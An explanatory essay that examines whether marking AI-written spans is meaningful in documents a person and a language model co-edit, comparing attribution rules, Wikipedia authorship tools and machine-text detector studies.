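# Can disclosing AI contributions span by span be meaningful in heavily co-edited documents?

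## What does it mean to disclose AI use span by span?

Span-level disclosure states or marks which parts of a document AI produced. A span is any continuous stretch of text, from a single word to several paragraphs. Document-level disclosure is more familiar, and uses a single statement about AI use to cover the whole text, such as a line at the end of an article or a ticked box on a submission form. A few courts have gone further and asked lawyers for the page and line numbers of AI-written passages.

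Marking passages is easy to picture when a writer pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and leaves it alone, but much harder when a person and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) co-edit a document, repeatedly revising each other's text. Suppose an analyst at a water company has to explain to the board why leakage rose last year. She writes a one-page outline with a few notes under each of five headings, and a model turns it into six pages. She cuts one section, rewrites the introduction and the recommendations, corrects two figures and moves several paragraphs. Then she asks the model to tighten the prose of the whole report, and it changes something in nearly every sentence. The board's secretary now asks her to state how she used AI.

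### How finely can she answer?

She has roughly five options, from the coarsest to the most detailed.

| Level | What the analyst might supply |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for the document | "I used AI to prepare this report." |
| Category of use | "I used AI to draft text and to edit language." |
| Section by section | "AI drafted sections 2 to 4. I wrote the introduction and the recommendations." |
| Span by span | "AI wrote page 3, lines 4 to 19, and the second sentence of the summary." |
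| Full process record | The outline, every prompt and reply, and each saved version with its time |

Most of these exist in practice. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition for programs that detect machine-written text, ends with a document-level declaration that some of its authors had AI help with the writing, but that AI generated no substantial parts. Categories of use are common in academic publishing. *Policy on AI-Assisting Tools* (Salatino, Fornari and Zdravkovic, 2024) gives computer-science workshop authors a template for naming their tools and choosing purposes from a fixed list, which includes "Paraphrase and reword". The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), written for scholarly publishers, has nine such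 categories. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposes eighteen, to cover the research as well as the writing.

Finer marking is rarer. Weekly (2026) has proposed an attribute that a web author could attach to any element of a page, so that a human-written article and the AI-generated sidebar next to it would carry separate labels. Quotation marks are an older form of span-level disclosure that readers already understand, though they work only for text that nobody has edited since. CEUR-WS's *Academic Ethics*, a policy text from the publisher of those workshop papers, has a level of AI help called "quotation", for machine-written text or code that an author includes as such.

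The table doesn't include a percentage. Weaver and colleagues considered setting a numerical threshold for when authors must disclose AI use, but decided against it because they saw no single or clear way to work out what proportion of a piece of research AI influenced.

It is tempting to see the five levels as a ladder on which each rung includes the one below. They don't quite work like that. From a category of use, the board learns what sort of help the analyst had but not where in the report it went. From a marked span it learns where, but not what sort: lines 4 to 19 might be the model's own argument, or they might be her notes turned into sentences. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, tries to supply both at once by attaching several codes to each document, chapter, section or paragraph. Three of them form the core:

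- Form, from F0 to F4, for how far someone or something reworked an existing text, from no change up to a restructured argument.
- Generation, from G0 to G5, for how the text came into being, from wholly human writing through single prompts and long conversations to an automated pipeline.
- Evaluation, from E0 to E4, for how much review the result had.

Three optional codes cover why the writer used AI, who steered the process, and whether anyone could reconstruct it afterwards. Separate codes are useful because an "AI-generated" label alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the text. An expert may have checked a model's paragraph line by line, while nobody may have checked one written by a person.

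Xexéo's worked example is the paper itself, which came out of a long conversation with a model. Xexéo codes it as F4 (restructured throughout), G4 (generated through iterative conversation) and E3 (fully reviewed by a person), but concedes that these codes describe the dominant process and don't hold for every paragraph. Xexéo also codes the paper's traceability as T2 when first classifying it and as T3 in the full worked example, citing the same conversation as evidence both times. If the scale's inventor can give one document two adjacent levels, other people labelling paragraph after paragraph probably will too. Xexéo does warn that more codes can bring inconsistency, fatigue and "false precision".

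### Disclosing, detecting, recording and certifying

People use "disclosure" loosely for at least four different activities.

Disclosure in the strict sense is a statement by the author. For research articles, Weaver and colleagues define it as any information about the use or contributions of AI that the article provides for transparency. The accuracy of a disclosure depends on what the author remembers, understands and is willing to admit.

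A detector is a program that estimates from the finished text alone whether a machine wrote it, so it works without the author's cooperation.

As people write, their software can keep a process record, which is a log of the keystrokes, pastes, prompts and successive versions that produced the document.

Certification is a signed promise by a named person that they have checked the document or take responsibility for it.

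For the leakage report, all four could give different results without anyone lying. The analyst discloses that she wrote the recommendations. A detector flags them as machine-written because the model edited them last. The log records forty minutes of typing in that section, then one large paste that replaced the typed text. Her head of department certifies that the figures are right but doesn't know who wrote what.

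Watermarks make the boundaries harder to see. In its July guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) requires companies that provide text-generating systems to put a machine-readable mark in the output and give people a means of detecting it. Finding such a mark differs from detection in the stricter sense, because the program reads something the provider planted rather than relying on the wording alone. The Commission also doesn't require providers to keep the full history of a piece of content, so a surviving mark could show that a model's output went into the leakage report without showing what the analyst did to it afterwards.

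Certification is the one that people most often treat as part of disclosure, because the two tend to appear in the same paragraph. The template from Salatino and colleagues has authors list their tools, then confirm that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. Those are separate claims, and the second can be minimal or substantial. Weaver and colleagues offer samples of both. In the minimal version, the authors state only that they "reviewed and edited all AI-generated content". In a fuller one, a named author has compared every study in the reference list with the original publication to confirm that the paper represents its findings correctly. A reader could use that second statement even if the authors had used no AI.

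### "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

In ordinary use, text is AI-generated if a model produced the wording, and AI-assisted if a person produced it with some help from a model. This distinction is good enough for easy cases, but people who write definitions draw the line between the two in different places.

The STM Association distinguishes refinement from drafting by how much the AI changes the text. Running a grammar checker over text "written primarily by humans" counts as refinement, while using AI to produce text from a prompt, or to "significantly expand on or rewrite text", counts as drafting. The analyst's last request, to tighten the prose, could therefore count as either, depending on how much the model changed.

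Weekly's web proposal distinguishes "ai-assisted" from "ai-generated" text by who wrote it first. According to Search Engine Journal, "ai-assisted" means a person wrote the text and AI edited or refined it, "ai-generated" means AI wrote it with human prompting, review or both, and "autonomous" means no human oversaw it. A whole page can also be labeled "mixed" if its sections differ.

The first draft of the European Union's voluntary code of practice on labelling drew the line in a third place. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked*, the draft reserved "fully AI-generated" for content that a system made autonomously, with no authentic human-authored content. Everything mixed was "AI-assisted", and the draft's examples included AI-generated text that mimics a particular person's style. Under the web proposal, such text would normally count as AI-generated.

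The model wrote the first full draft of the leakage report from the analyst's outline, so the report is AI-generated under the web labels. The exception is the introduction, which is AI-assisted because the analyst wrote it and the model polished it. Under the EU's first draft, the whole report is AI-assisted. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026), the second draft dropped the EU's distinction completely. The Commission's July guidelines treat content that mixes human and machine material as synthetic, provided the machine's part goes beyond standard editing.

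Perhaps no scheme with only two labels could have worked. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes AI's part in writing through several factors, each on a continuous spectrum. One is replaceability, the degree to which the writer could have produced the text without AI. The analyst could certainly have written her own introduction, but she may not have been able to write the six pages by the deadline, and neither label can show that difference.

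### Six kinds of human-AI text

A better vocabulary comes from PAN, a long-running series of competitions in authorship analysis, whose organizers had to sort actual documents. In 2025, PAN asked teams to build programs that assign a text to one of six categories. Bevendorff and colleagues, who ran the competition, defined the categories with ethical and intellectual accountability in mind. They filled them with texts largely from existing research collections, which give a fair idea of what each category covers.

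1. **Fully human-written.** Student essays and news articles, among other things.
2. **Human-written, then machine-polished.** For one collection, researchers took 300 human texts and told models to polish them, in some runs by changing a set share of the words, anywhere from 1% to 75%.
3. **Machine-written, then machine-humanized.** A model writes a peer review of a scientific paper, and a model then rewrites it to pass as human work.
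4. **Human-initiated, then machine-continued.** A person begins a story, a recipe or a speech, and a model carries on from there.
5. **Deeply mixed.** In 1,447 recorded sessions, people wrote stories and arguments alongside GPT-3, an early language model. They could ask it for sentences whenever they liked and accept or reject what it offered.
6. **Machine-written, then human-edited.** Eighteen professional writers reworked paragraphs that models had produced.

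The third category contains no human writing, so "mixed" is not an accurate label for it. The second is so broad that a text with 1% of its words changed gets the same label as one with 75% changed.

For marking spans, what matters most is whether the contributions sit side by side or overlap. When a model continues a human opening, a careful writer could point to the boundary between the two contributions. Deeply mixed text has many such boundaries, at least until someone edits across them, as some of the people working with GPT-3 did. In polishing, humanizing and human editing, one contributor reworks another's words, so both contributions occupy the same span and no boundary separates them.

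The competition results suggest that this difference is real. The top-ranked program recognised about 95% of the deeply mixed texts but only about 2% of the machine-written texts that people had then edited. Some of that gap is due to the training data, in which only 1,368 of the 288,918 examples were in the edited category. Recognising that a document is deeply mixed also falls far short of locating the boundaries between its human and machine text. Still, Bevendorff and colleagues think that human edits often obscure the origin of machine-written text, roughly as one would expect if the edits lie on top of it.

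Even six categories are too few, because each describes a history of one or two steps and real documents have more. Bevendorff and colleagues collected some texts from their own daily work that had gone through three steps: people wrote drafts, GPT-4o polished them, and the authors then edited the result. The collection was used only for the fully human, machine-polished and human-edited categories, so the final versions were apparently labelled as machine-written and then human-edited, although a person had written the first draft. The leakage report went through four steps, and it partly fits at least three of the categories but none of them well.

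### What disclosure might be for

The people who write disclosure rules don't agree on why someone like the board's secretary wants to know. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026) report in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* that respondents to an international consultation debated whether disclosure should mainly serve accountability, reproducibility, ethical transparency or all of these. Across research, courts, publishing and regulation, there are six purposes to keep apart.

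- **Checking for errors.** A reader who knows which passages came from a model can look there first for invented citations and wrong figures.
- **Fixing responsibility.** If a claim turns out to be false, someone identifiable should have to answer for it.
- **Giving credit.** Examiners, employers and copyright offices want to know how much of a work is the person's own.
- **Protecting confidentiality.** Clients and patients have an interest in knowing whether somebody put their private information into an outside company's system.
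- **Keeping testimony authentic.** A witness statement is supposed to contain what the witness remembers, preferably in the witness's own words.
- **Letting overseers see what machines do.** The European Commission names market surveillance authorities and independent researchers among those who should benefit from marked output, and an organisation that hands work to AI systems has the same need to know which work they did.

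## Who wrote a sentence that a person and a machine have both edited?

Any span-by-span disclosure needs an attribution rule to determine which spans count as the machine's. The rule might credit text to whoever typed it first, or to whoever changed it last. If nobody edits a pasted paragraph, all the obvious rules give the same result, and people can use one without noticing that they have chosen it, but two edits to a single sentence are enough for the rules to give different results.

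### One sentence, four rules

A lawyer is writing a memo about a new court rule on filing documents. The sentence below goes through three versions.

1. The model drafts: "The new rule reduces filing errors in most courts."
2. The lawyer looks at the figures, finds that this is wrong, and changes it: "The new rule has not reduced filing errors in most courts."
3. She asks the model to polish the paragraph, and it produces: "Filing errors in most courts have not fallen under the new rule."

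There are at least four ways to decide who wrote the last version, and someone could defend each of them.

Under a last-rewrite rule, a sentence belongs to whoever reworked it most recently. That was the model, so all 12 words are the machine's.

A first-appearance rule credits each word to whoever used it first. If we ignore capital letters and word order, eight of the words come from the model's draft. The model added "have", "fallen" and "under" when it polished the sentence, so it gets 11 words and the lawyer gets one, "not". This count treats "have" as a different word from the lawyer's "has". A program that treated them as forms of the same word would credit her with two words and the model with ten.

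A source-of-claim rule attributes a sentence to whoever made its claim. The model claimed that the rule discussed in the sentence works, the lawyer claimed that it doesn't, and the final sentence states her claim. Under this rule, the sentence is hers and none of it needs to be marked as AI-written.

Finally, an any-involvement rule marks whatever a model has touched at any stage, which is the whole sentence.

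An honest lawyer could therefore mark all of the sentence as AI-written, all of it except "not", or none of it. Marking all but "not" credits her with only a twelfth of the sentence, even though she reversed its meaning, so that option is less fair than it may look.

In the reverse case, the lawyer asks a chatbot why errors might not have fallen, and it replies that courts adopting the rule also began counting errors they had previously ignored. She finds this convincing, closes the chat, and types into her memo, "Clerks now log mistakes that they used to let pass." The argument came from the model, although she typed every word herself.

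| Attribution rule | The polished sentence (12 words) | The retyped argument (10 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Last rewrite | Machine 12 | Person 10 |
| First appearance of each word | Machine 11, person 1 | Person 10, or person 8 and machine 2 if the chat counts as an earlier version |
| Source of the claim | Person | Machine |
| Any AI involvement | All marked | All marked, if anyone knows about the chat |

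If the chat counts, the machine is credited with two words, "that" and "they", from which a reader can learn little about where the argument came from.

This problem predates chatbots. In *Attributing Authorship of Revisioned Content*, De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013) pointed out that even when software such as Google Docs records every edit, one can't be sure whether an editor is retyping a passage, copying it from paper or inventing it. They concluded that there is "no a-priori correct way to infer authorship" from a series of versions, but still built a system to infer it.

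### How git blame and Wikipedia tools choose

Programmers have used span-level attribution for years. Git, a widely used system for storing successive versions of code, has a command called git blame that shows who last modified each line. This is a last-rewrite rule with the line as its unit, so a person who fixes one character is credited with the whole line. The rule suits someone who is hunting for a fault and wants to ask whoever touched the code most recently, but Flöck (2016) observes in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text* that it doesn't suit someone who wants to know where the code came from.

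If the memo were a code file with one sentence per line, git blame would attribute the entire final sentence to the model. But the command also has an option to ignore chosen revisions. If the lawyer's firm decides that polishing doesn't count and sets the command to skip that revision, it should attribute the whole sentence to the lawyer instead, because she was the last person to change it before the polish.

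A rule that credits text to whoever last rewrote it works badly for Wikipedia, because vandals often blank a page and the person who restores it would become the author of the whole article. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky worried that people might do this on purpose, deleting a page under a fake identity and restoring it under their own. Accurate credit also has a practical use, since people who reuse an article have to link to its history or cite its most prominent authors.

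Their solution, which they call earliest plausible attribution, is a first-appearance rule with some safeguards:

1. Split every version of the page into words.
2. Compare the newest version with all earlier versions, so that text someone deleted and later restored still finds its origin.
3. Discard matches too short to suggest copying, because two people can easily both write "such that". For most of their Wikipedia tests, the cutoff was four words in a row.
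4. Give each word the earliest origin that any remaining match allows.

In symbols, the origin of a word *w* is the minimum of origin(*m*(*w*)) over all remaining matches *m*, where *m*(*w*) is the earlier word that *m* pairs with *w*. If no match remains, *w* is new and is credited to whoever saved the current version.

The result depends heavily on how far back the program looks. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky ran this method on 75 heavily edited articles, alongside a simpler one that compares each version only with the version just before it. Both methods are supposed to credit the first writer, but they disagreed about the origin of more than 75% of the words, mostly because of deleted and restored text. Disclosing only that "a first-appearance rule" was used would therefore not have settled who gets credit for most of the words.

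*WikiWho* (Flöck and Acosta, 2014) introduced the best-known tool of this kind, also called WikiWho. The tool treats a page as paragraphs that contain sentences that contain words. If a whole paragraph or sentence has appeared before, its words keep their earlier authors, and the tool compares only the remaining text word by word with the previous version. Flöck uses these larger units because identical words can make different claims in different places. Suppose one editor writes "A theory is" in front of statement A, and another later writes the same words in front of statement B. Only the later editor has called B a theory, so crediting those words to the earlier editor would be a mistake. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) applied an extended WikiWho to the English Wikipedia, covering about 13.5 billion words and symbols, and cites tests in which the tool identified the original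 contributor correctly 95% of the time.

WikiWho would nevertheless credit the lawyer with none of her sentence. The polished sentence doesn't match any earlier one, so the tool would compare it word by word with the previous version. The longest stretch the two share is "filing errors in most courts", which comes from the model's draft. WikiWho would treat everything after that stretch, including "not", as newly written by the model. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky's program would also credit her with nothing, because no run of four words containing "not" survives the polish.

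This is only a minor criticism of either tool, because both trace text that people copy, move and restore in long articles, and a lone "not" is too common to follow for that purpose. But it means their accuracy on Wikipedia can't be assumed to carry over to documents in which a model rewords every sentence.

Researchers who study Wikipedia have also chosen opposite rules for restored text, depending on their purpose. *Mind Your POV* (2018) examined the language that editors use, and treated an editor who puts back someone else's words as at least partly responsible for them. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016) analysed individual editors' posts in debates about deleting articles, and used WikiWho so that editors who restored text would not get credit for writing it. Both choices seem right, because an editor who restores a slanted sentence to an encyclopedia article has endorsed it, but an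 editor can repair a vandalised debate page without joining the debate.

### Does enough paraphrasing change the author?

In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, people replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals is left, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this with text in *A Ship of Theseus*. They took seven collections, including news articles, scientific abstracts, stories and restaurant reviews, with texts on the same subjects by people and by six language models. Four paraphrasing programs rewrote each test text three times in a row. The researchers trained classifiers on unparaphrased texts to identify whether the author was a person or one of the six models, and if so which one.

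With the original author counted as the right answer, the best classifier scored 0.77 on the original texts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.33 after ChatGPT paraphrased the texts once, then to 0.31 and 0.29 after the second and third rounds. Tripto and colleagues then rescored the same paraphrased texts with ChatGPT as the right answer, and the drop after the first round shrank from 57.1% to 6.9%.

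Neither key always gives the better score. In tests that only separated human from machine text, counting the paraphraser as the author raised a trained detector's score from 0.51 to 0.88 on informal answers but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.60 on news articles.

Nearly all of the change in style came with the first ChatGPT paraphrase, and later rounds added little. A gentler program that rewrote one sentence at a time had less effect, leaving a score of 0.55 after one round. Throughout, the texts' style changed much more than their content. Tripto and colleagues conclude that authorship should depend on the task. When the task concerns ideas, as in a scientific article, they would keep the original author. When it concerns whose style or probability distribution a text follows, as in detection, they think substantial paraphrasing should change the author.

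That conclusion seems right, though the experiment supports one half of it better than the other. The classifier's results show that ChatGPT has a recognisable style, but they don't establish that it is the author in a legal sense. The argument for still treating the original writer as the author rests on theories of authorship rather than on the scores. The setup was also simpler than co-editing, since no person edited the text between rounds and the models used one generic instruction to paraphrase. If someone had reversed a sentence's meaning by adding "not" between the first and second rounds, the style measurements would probably have barely changed.

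### Contributions that no span can carry

All of these rules assign authorship of the words that remain in the final text. Much of what people and models do to a document leaves no words behind, or leaves words credited to someone else.

Deletion is the clearest example of an edit that leaves no text to label. Git's documentation warns that the blame report "does not tell you anything about lines which have been deleted or replaced", yet some kinds of editing consist mostly of such changes. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote audio descriptions, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. When they started from a poor AI draft, they deleted an average of 11.3 clips per session, usually because a nearby clip already gave the same information. These deletions improved the finished narration but are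 not visible in it.

A separate record can hold deletions. Flöck and colleagues keep every deleted word along with the revisions that removed it. Coding Horror's *Mixing Oil and Water*, a developer's account of measuring authorship on a collaboratively edited site, describes calculating each contributor's percentage by adding up the size of their insertions and deletions, with double weight for the original author. However, there is still nowhere on the page to mark a deleted paragraph.

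Selection is harder to see. If a model offers the lawyer five opening sentences and she picks the fourth, her judgement has shaped the memo, yet every word of the opening is the machine's. An editor who leaves text unchanged may also have made a judgement, or may not have considered it at all. In the audio description study, an AI draft for an origami video gave the turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90. One of 13 editors corrected it. All 14 people who worked from the better draft of a clip from *Tangled* kept its description of Rapunzel wedging a chair against a door. Span-by-span marking would credit the editor who fixed the angle with a single number. It would mark unchanged machine text the same way whether people had checked and approved it or, like the other 12 editors, had missed an error in it.

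Reordering creates a separate problem for attribution. The beginners merged clips, split them, and moved them to match the action on screen. When they worked from better drafts, about half of their timing changes left the words unchanged. In written documents, moving a passage can make the mover look like its author, because ordinary comparison software often loses track of text that has been moved far. It then treats the passage as deleted in one place and newly written in another, as Flöck and colleagues explain.

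Edits can also hide who wrote the outline. The water company analyst chose the five headings for her leakage report, which determined what the board would and wouldn't read about. If the model reworded all five, the report would still follow her structure, but the headings would no longer be in her words.

The choice of question comes before the outline. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, discuss how researchers in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, should report AI's help. They treat formulating a problem as a separate stage from solving it, checking the solution and writing it up. AI's role in this stage can vary. At the low end, a person gives the model a precise question. In the middle, the person supplies a broad aim and the model turns it into a question that changes the direction of the research. At the high end,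 the model identifies the question from little more than the name of a field and explains why it would matter. A mathematician could type every word of a paper whose question came from a model, and no marking of the text would show where the question came from.

### Is span attribution incoherent, or just unfinished?

A sceptic can reasonably object that labelling a span as the machine's assumes that each stretch of text has one owner and that the owners' shares add up to the document. Co-editing breaks both assumptions. The lawyer's "not" reverses the memo's claim, but only because the model's draft supplied a claim to reverse. Tian and Narayanan describe the same dependence on a larger scale, in which a person's simplification of a problem may make possible an AI-generated lemma (an intermediate result) that the rest of a human proof builds on. They reject percentage splits partly for this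 reason, and partly because the amount of text, the time spent, the number of proof steps and the originality of the work can all give different figures.

The sceptic can then add that more evidence wouldn't help. We already know the complete history of the worked sentence, and the rules still give different answers about who wrote it. If the complete history can't settle the question, a better investigation couldn't confirm that "AI wrote page 3, lines 4 to 19". That claim sounds like a fact about the document, but much of its content comes from a convention that the reader never sees.

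Defenders of span-level disclosure can accept nearly all of this and reply that the writer should state which convention the disclosure follows. Someone with the right records could check whether "A model was the last to reword these lines" is true. Programmers use git blame without believing that the last person to edit a line invented it. WikiWho's 95% figure makes sense for the same reason. Its developers had chosen to ask who first introduced each word, which gave them a right answer to test against.

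We can test this reply by asking whether two people with the same history and the same declared rule would mark the same spans. Under the last-rewrite and first-appearance rules they should, if the declaration is detailed enough. It has to specify the unit of text, whether "has" and "have" are the same word, how to treat moved or restored text, whether a chat counts as an earlier version, and whether any revisions don't count. These details can't be left to whoever writes the software, because the machine's share of one 12-word sentence has come out as 12, 11, 10 or 0 words depending on how we settled them. Few disclosure forms have room for that much detail, and few readers would read it all.

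The source-of-claim rule does worse because the model's polish changed the lawyer's claim, although both versions seem to say that the new rule hasn't worked. She wrote that the new rule "has not reduced" errors, which is a claim about cause and effect. The polished version says that errors "have not fallen under the new rule", which is only a claim about the trend. If a rush of inexperienced filers pushed errors up while the new rule pushed them down by the same amount, her sentence would be false and the model's would be true. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whose claim the memo now makes. Declaring the source-of-claim rule doesn't settle that, because someone still has to interpret the sentence.

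Anyone with the edit history can easily apply the any-involvement rule. But once a model has tightened the prose of a whole report, the rule marks all of it, and the board learns no more than it would from a document-level disclosure.

So the reply does show that span-level disclosure can be coherent, at least under some rules. But the rules a program can apply consistently are about wording, while many readers care about claims. The lawyer's case was awkward because her contribution was one short word, and Tian and Narayanan make a similar point about proofs. A lemma of a few lines may deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle to a theorem, because its length "does not measure its importance".

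The sceptic's case is too broad. Suppose the leakage report also has an appendix that a model wrote in one go at the analyst's request and that nobody edited afterwards. The model wrote both the first and last versions, the claims are the model's, and a model was certainly involved. All four rules give the same result, so "AI wrote the appendix" is clear without further explanation. The sceptic's objection therefore holds for the pages that the analyst and the model both reworked, but not for the appendix. The previous section drew the same distinction between contributions that sit side by side and contributions that overlap, and a single document can contain both.

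Tian and Narayanan propose a similar policy for research papers. If authors can identify distinct components, such as a lemma or a construction, they should say which ones they developed with AI. If a long collaboration has made the components hard to separate, an account of the whole paper that identifies any decisive contributions may be more appropriate. Like Xexéo, they distinguish origin from verification, so an AI-supplied lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution even after the authors have checked it line by line. A rule that attributed text to a person once they had approved it would hide where the text came from.

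Disclosure can also describe the edits instead of naming owners. *WikiSTAR* (2026) presents a tool for tracking the scientific content of Wikipedia articles. It sorts changes to each section into ten types, so users can see what an edit did as well as who made it. A similar description would help with the example sentence: "A model drafted this, the lawyer reversed its claim, and a model reworded it." This is accurate under any attribution rule, and it shows both places where the meaning could have gone wrong. But it takes longer to read than the sentence it describes, and someone must have kept track of all three steps.

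## Can the finished text show which parts, or how much, a machine wrote?

Usually nobody has recorded which parts of a document a machine wrote. The water company's board secretary has only the finished leakage report, and perhaps the prompt that started it, and would like software to work out who wrote what. The secretary might want the machine's passages marked, or might settle for a single number, such as 60% the analyst's own work. Researchers have built programs that attempt each.

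### How detectors label words and sentences

Many detectors start from surprisal, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, based on the words before it. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 6.9. Text written by one model tends to be predictable to others, so these detectors, which researchers call metric-based, can compute a text's average surprisal, or a related measure, and flag the text if the result crosses a threshold.

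The average surprisal (how unpredictable each word is) over a whole essay can help show whether a machine wrote it, but the surprisal of one word is very little evidence of who chose it. For example, "of" is predictable after "the number" whether a person or a machine is writing.

Trained detectors can use meaning, rhythm and the neighbouring sentences as well as predictability. Their developers collect texts in which they know who wrote each part, then adjust a language model until its labels match the known ones. The detector can label every word and give each sentence the majority label, or it can label sentences directly. *Spotting AI's Touch* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses the whole text to score each sentence for how heavily AI has paraphrased it, which suits polished text better than a yes-or-no label.

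Finding a span takes more than labelling its words, because a program that judges word by word can break one machine passage into several pieces or run two together. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration*, deal with this in several steps:

1. Label each word as the beginning of a machine span, the inside of one, or human text. Rule out impossible sequences, such as an "inside" that directly follows human text.
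2. Separately estimate, for each word, how likely it is to be the first or last word of a machine span.
3. Score each candidate span by adding up the log-probabilities that its words lie inside a machine span, plus weighted log-probabilities for its start and its end.
4. If two candidates overlap too much, keep the one with the higher score.
5. Turn the score into a stated confidence, and adjust it on separate texts so that spans marked as 80% likely turn out to be the machine's about 80% of the time.

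The last step would matter most to an editor deciding whether to question an author. When Yin and Wang left it out, the detector labelled text about as accurately as before, but the typical gap between its confidence scores and how often it was right doubled, from 0.06 to 0.12.

### Finding machine passages that nobody has edited since

In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors can label text word by word. They took 11,200 human texts, split equally among news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Their software picked a run of sentences, had one of four language models paraphrase it, put the result back, and repeated this with other runs. The finished texts averaged almost 4,000 words, with about four machine passages each.

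Su and colleagues needed attribution rules to create the answer key, and they used different ones for sentences and words. They attributed every sentence in a paraphrased passage to the machine, which is a last-rewrite rule. They attributed a word to the human author if it appeared in the same form in the original passage, which is close to a first-appearance rule. They present this as one reasonable definition among many.

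F1, a score from 0 to 1, combines the share of a detector's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On this measure, the metric-based detectors averaged 0.462 over the word and sentence tests, about the same as random labelling. The best trained model scored 0.831 on words and 0.966 on sentences.

The detector did very well on sentences. Its word score was lower, at least partly because it had to guess which words of a paraphrase were already in an original it had never seen. The same trained model also did fairly well on kinds of text and language models that were missing from its training data, with word scores between about 0.77 and 0.85. It did much worse when Su and colleagues tested it on another collection, which used a different procedure to combine human and machine text. So the detector had learned something about how its training texts were put together as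 well as how machines write.

Scientific prose seems to be harder. Yin and Wang had models from four families polish, paraphrase or rewrite human scientific writing to different degrees, producing 100,000 labelled samples. Their detector reached a span-level F1 of 74.36 out of 100. Two earlier methods that could also locate spans, one of them from Li and colleagues, scored 68.42 and 66.25. If the detector's two kinds of error were equally common, a score of 74 would mean that about a quarter of the spans it marked were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the machine-written spans. That might help a journal editor decide where to look, but it is a poor basis for a statement that a court or an employer would treat as fact.

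In both studies, the machine worked last, so a paraphrased passage had clear boundaries and was in the model's style throughout. The same is true of the unedited appendix to the leakage report, and a good detector might well find it. The rest of the report lacks these features because the analyst and the model took turns.

### What happens when people choose and edit

Detectors did much worse on texts that people had co-written with AI, at least with the tools of a few years ago. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on 1,445 essays that 63 people had written with an assistant based on GPT-3. These essays were much like the texts in the PAN competition's deeply mixed category. The answer key labeled each sentence as human, machine or, if a writer had edited a suggestion, collaborative.

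Zeng and colleagues measured success by kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their best realistic method scored 0.40. The score rose to 0.52 only when they gave the software the true location of every change of author, which no real user would have.

Frequent changes of author were part of the trouble. In nearly half of the test essays, the average stretch by one author was three sentences or fewer, and these essays had about 14 changes of author each. A short stretch gives a detector little style to work with. Programs that first divided an essay into stretches also missed many of the changes, and so gave a single label to sentences by different authors. Judging each sentence separately worked better for these essays. When the stretches averaged more than six sentences and the software was given the true boundaries, the best classifier reached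 0.67.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that another cause was the writers' choice of which machine sentences to keep. The writers presumably kept the ones that sounded most like themselves, so the surviving machine sentences were unusually similar to human writing. The previous section described selection as a contribution that leaves no words to mark. Here it also seems to have made the machine's words harder to recognise.

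GPT-3 is an old model and detectors have improved since, so 0.40 doesn't establish the current limit. But the score was low because of short stretches, selection and light edits, which are what co-editing consists of, regardless of the model's age.

Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) studied editing on its own in *Beemo*. They collected 2,187 texts from ten language models and had experienced editors correct the facts and improve the style. Two other models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, separately edited the same texts. The researchers then tested how well 33 versions of various detectors could tell the edited texts from human writing. The table shows the scores for Binoculars, the best overall of the detectors that need no training. Each score is the probability that Binoculars ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

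| Version of the machine's text | Binoculars' score against human text |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.9% |
| Edited by Llama 3.1 | 79.9% |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 78.2% |
| Edited by a human expert | 61.2% |

The experts got this result because a person made the changes, not simply because they changed more. By one measure, they changed about 70% of a text on average, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama. The size of the effect varied, and one simpler detector's score fell only from 87.8% to 78.0% after expert editing. Artemova and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, and the models that wrote the texts are all several generations old.

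Whether Binoculars failed here depends on the attribution rule. Artemova and colleagues counted a text as the machine's even after an expert had reworked it. But if someone has changed 70% of a text, a detector that scores it as more human isn't obviously wrong. The researchers also ran the test with the experts' versions counted as human, to see whether detectors could separate them from the unedited drafts. Binoculars scored 76.8%, so itSeparated the edited texts from the machine drafts better than it separated them from human writing. That seems to describe the edited texts fairly, but it doesn't show which words the machine wrote.

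### Sorting documents by degree

Software might do better at estimating how heavily a model was involved in a whole document than at finding the boundaries between human and machine text, which is hard. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes of involvement. The first is purely human text. In the second, a model makes small changes sentence by sentence. In the third, the model has the full human text and may restructure it. In the fourth, it gets only a short opening and writes the rest. The human originals were news articles, introductions to computer-science papers and five-sentence stories, and the models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

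The trained detector's accuracy ranged from 73% on paper introductions reworked by GPT-4o to 99.7% on stories reworked by Claude. Its accuracy on news articles from GPT-4o was 98%.

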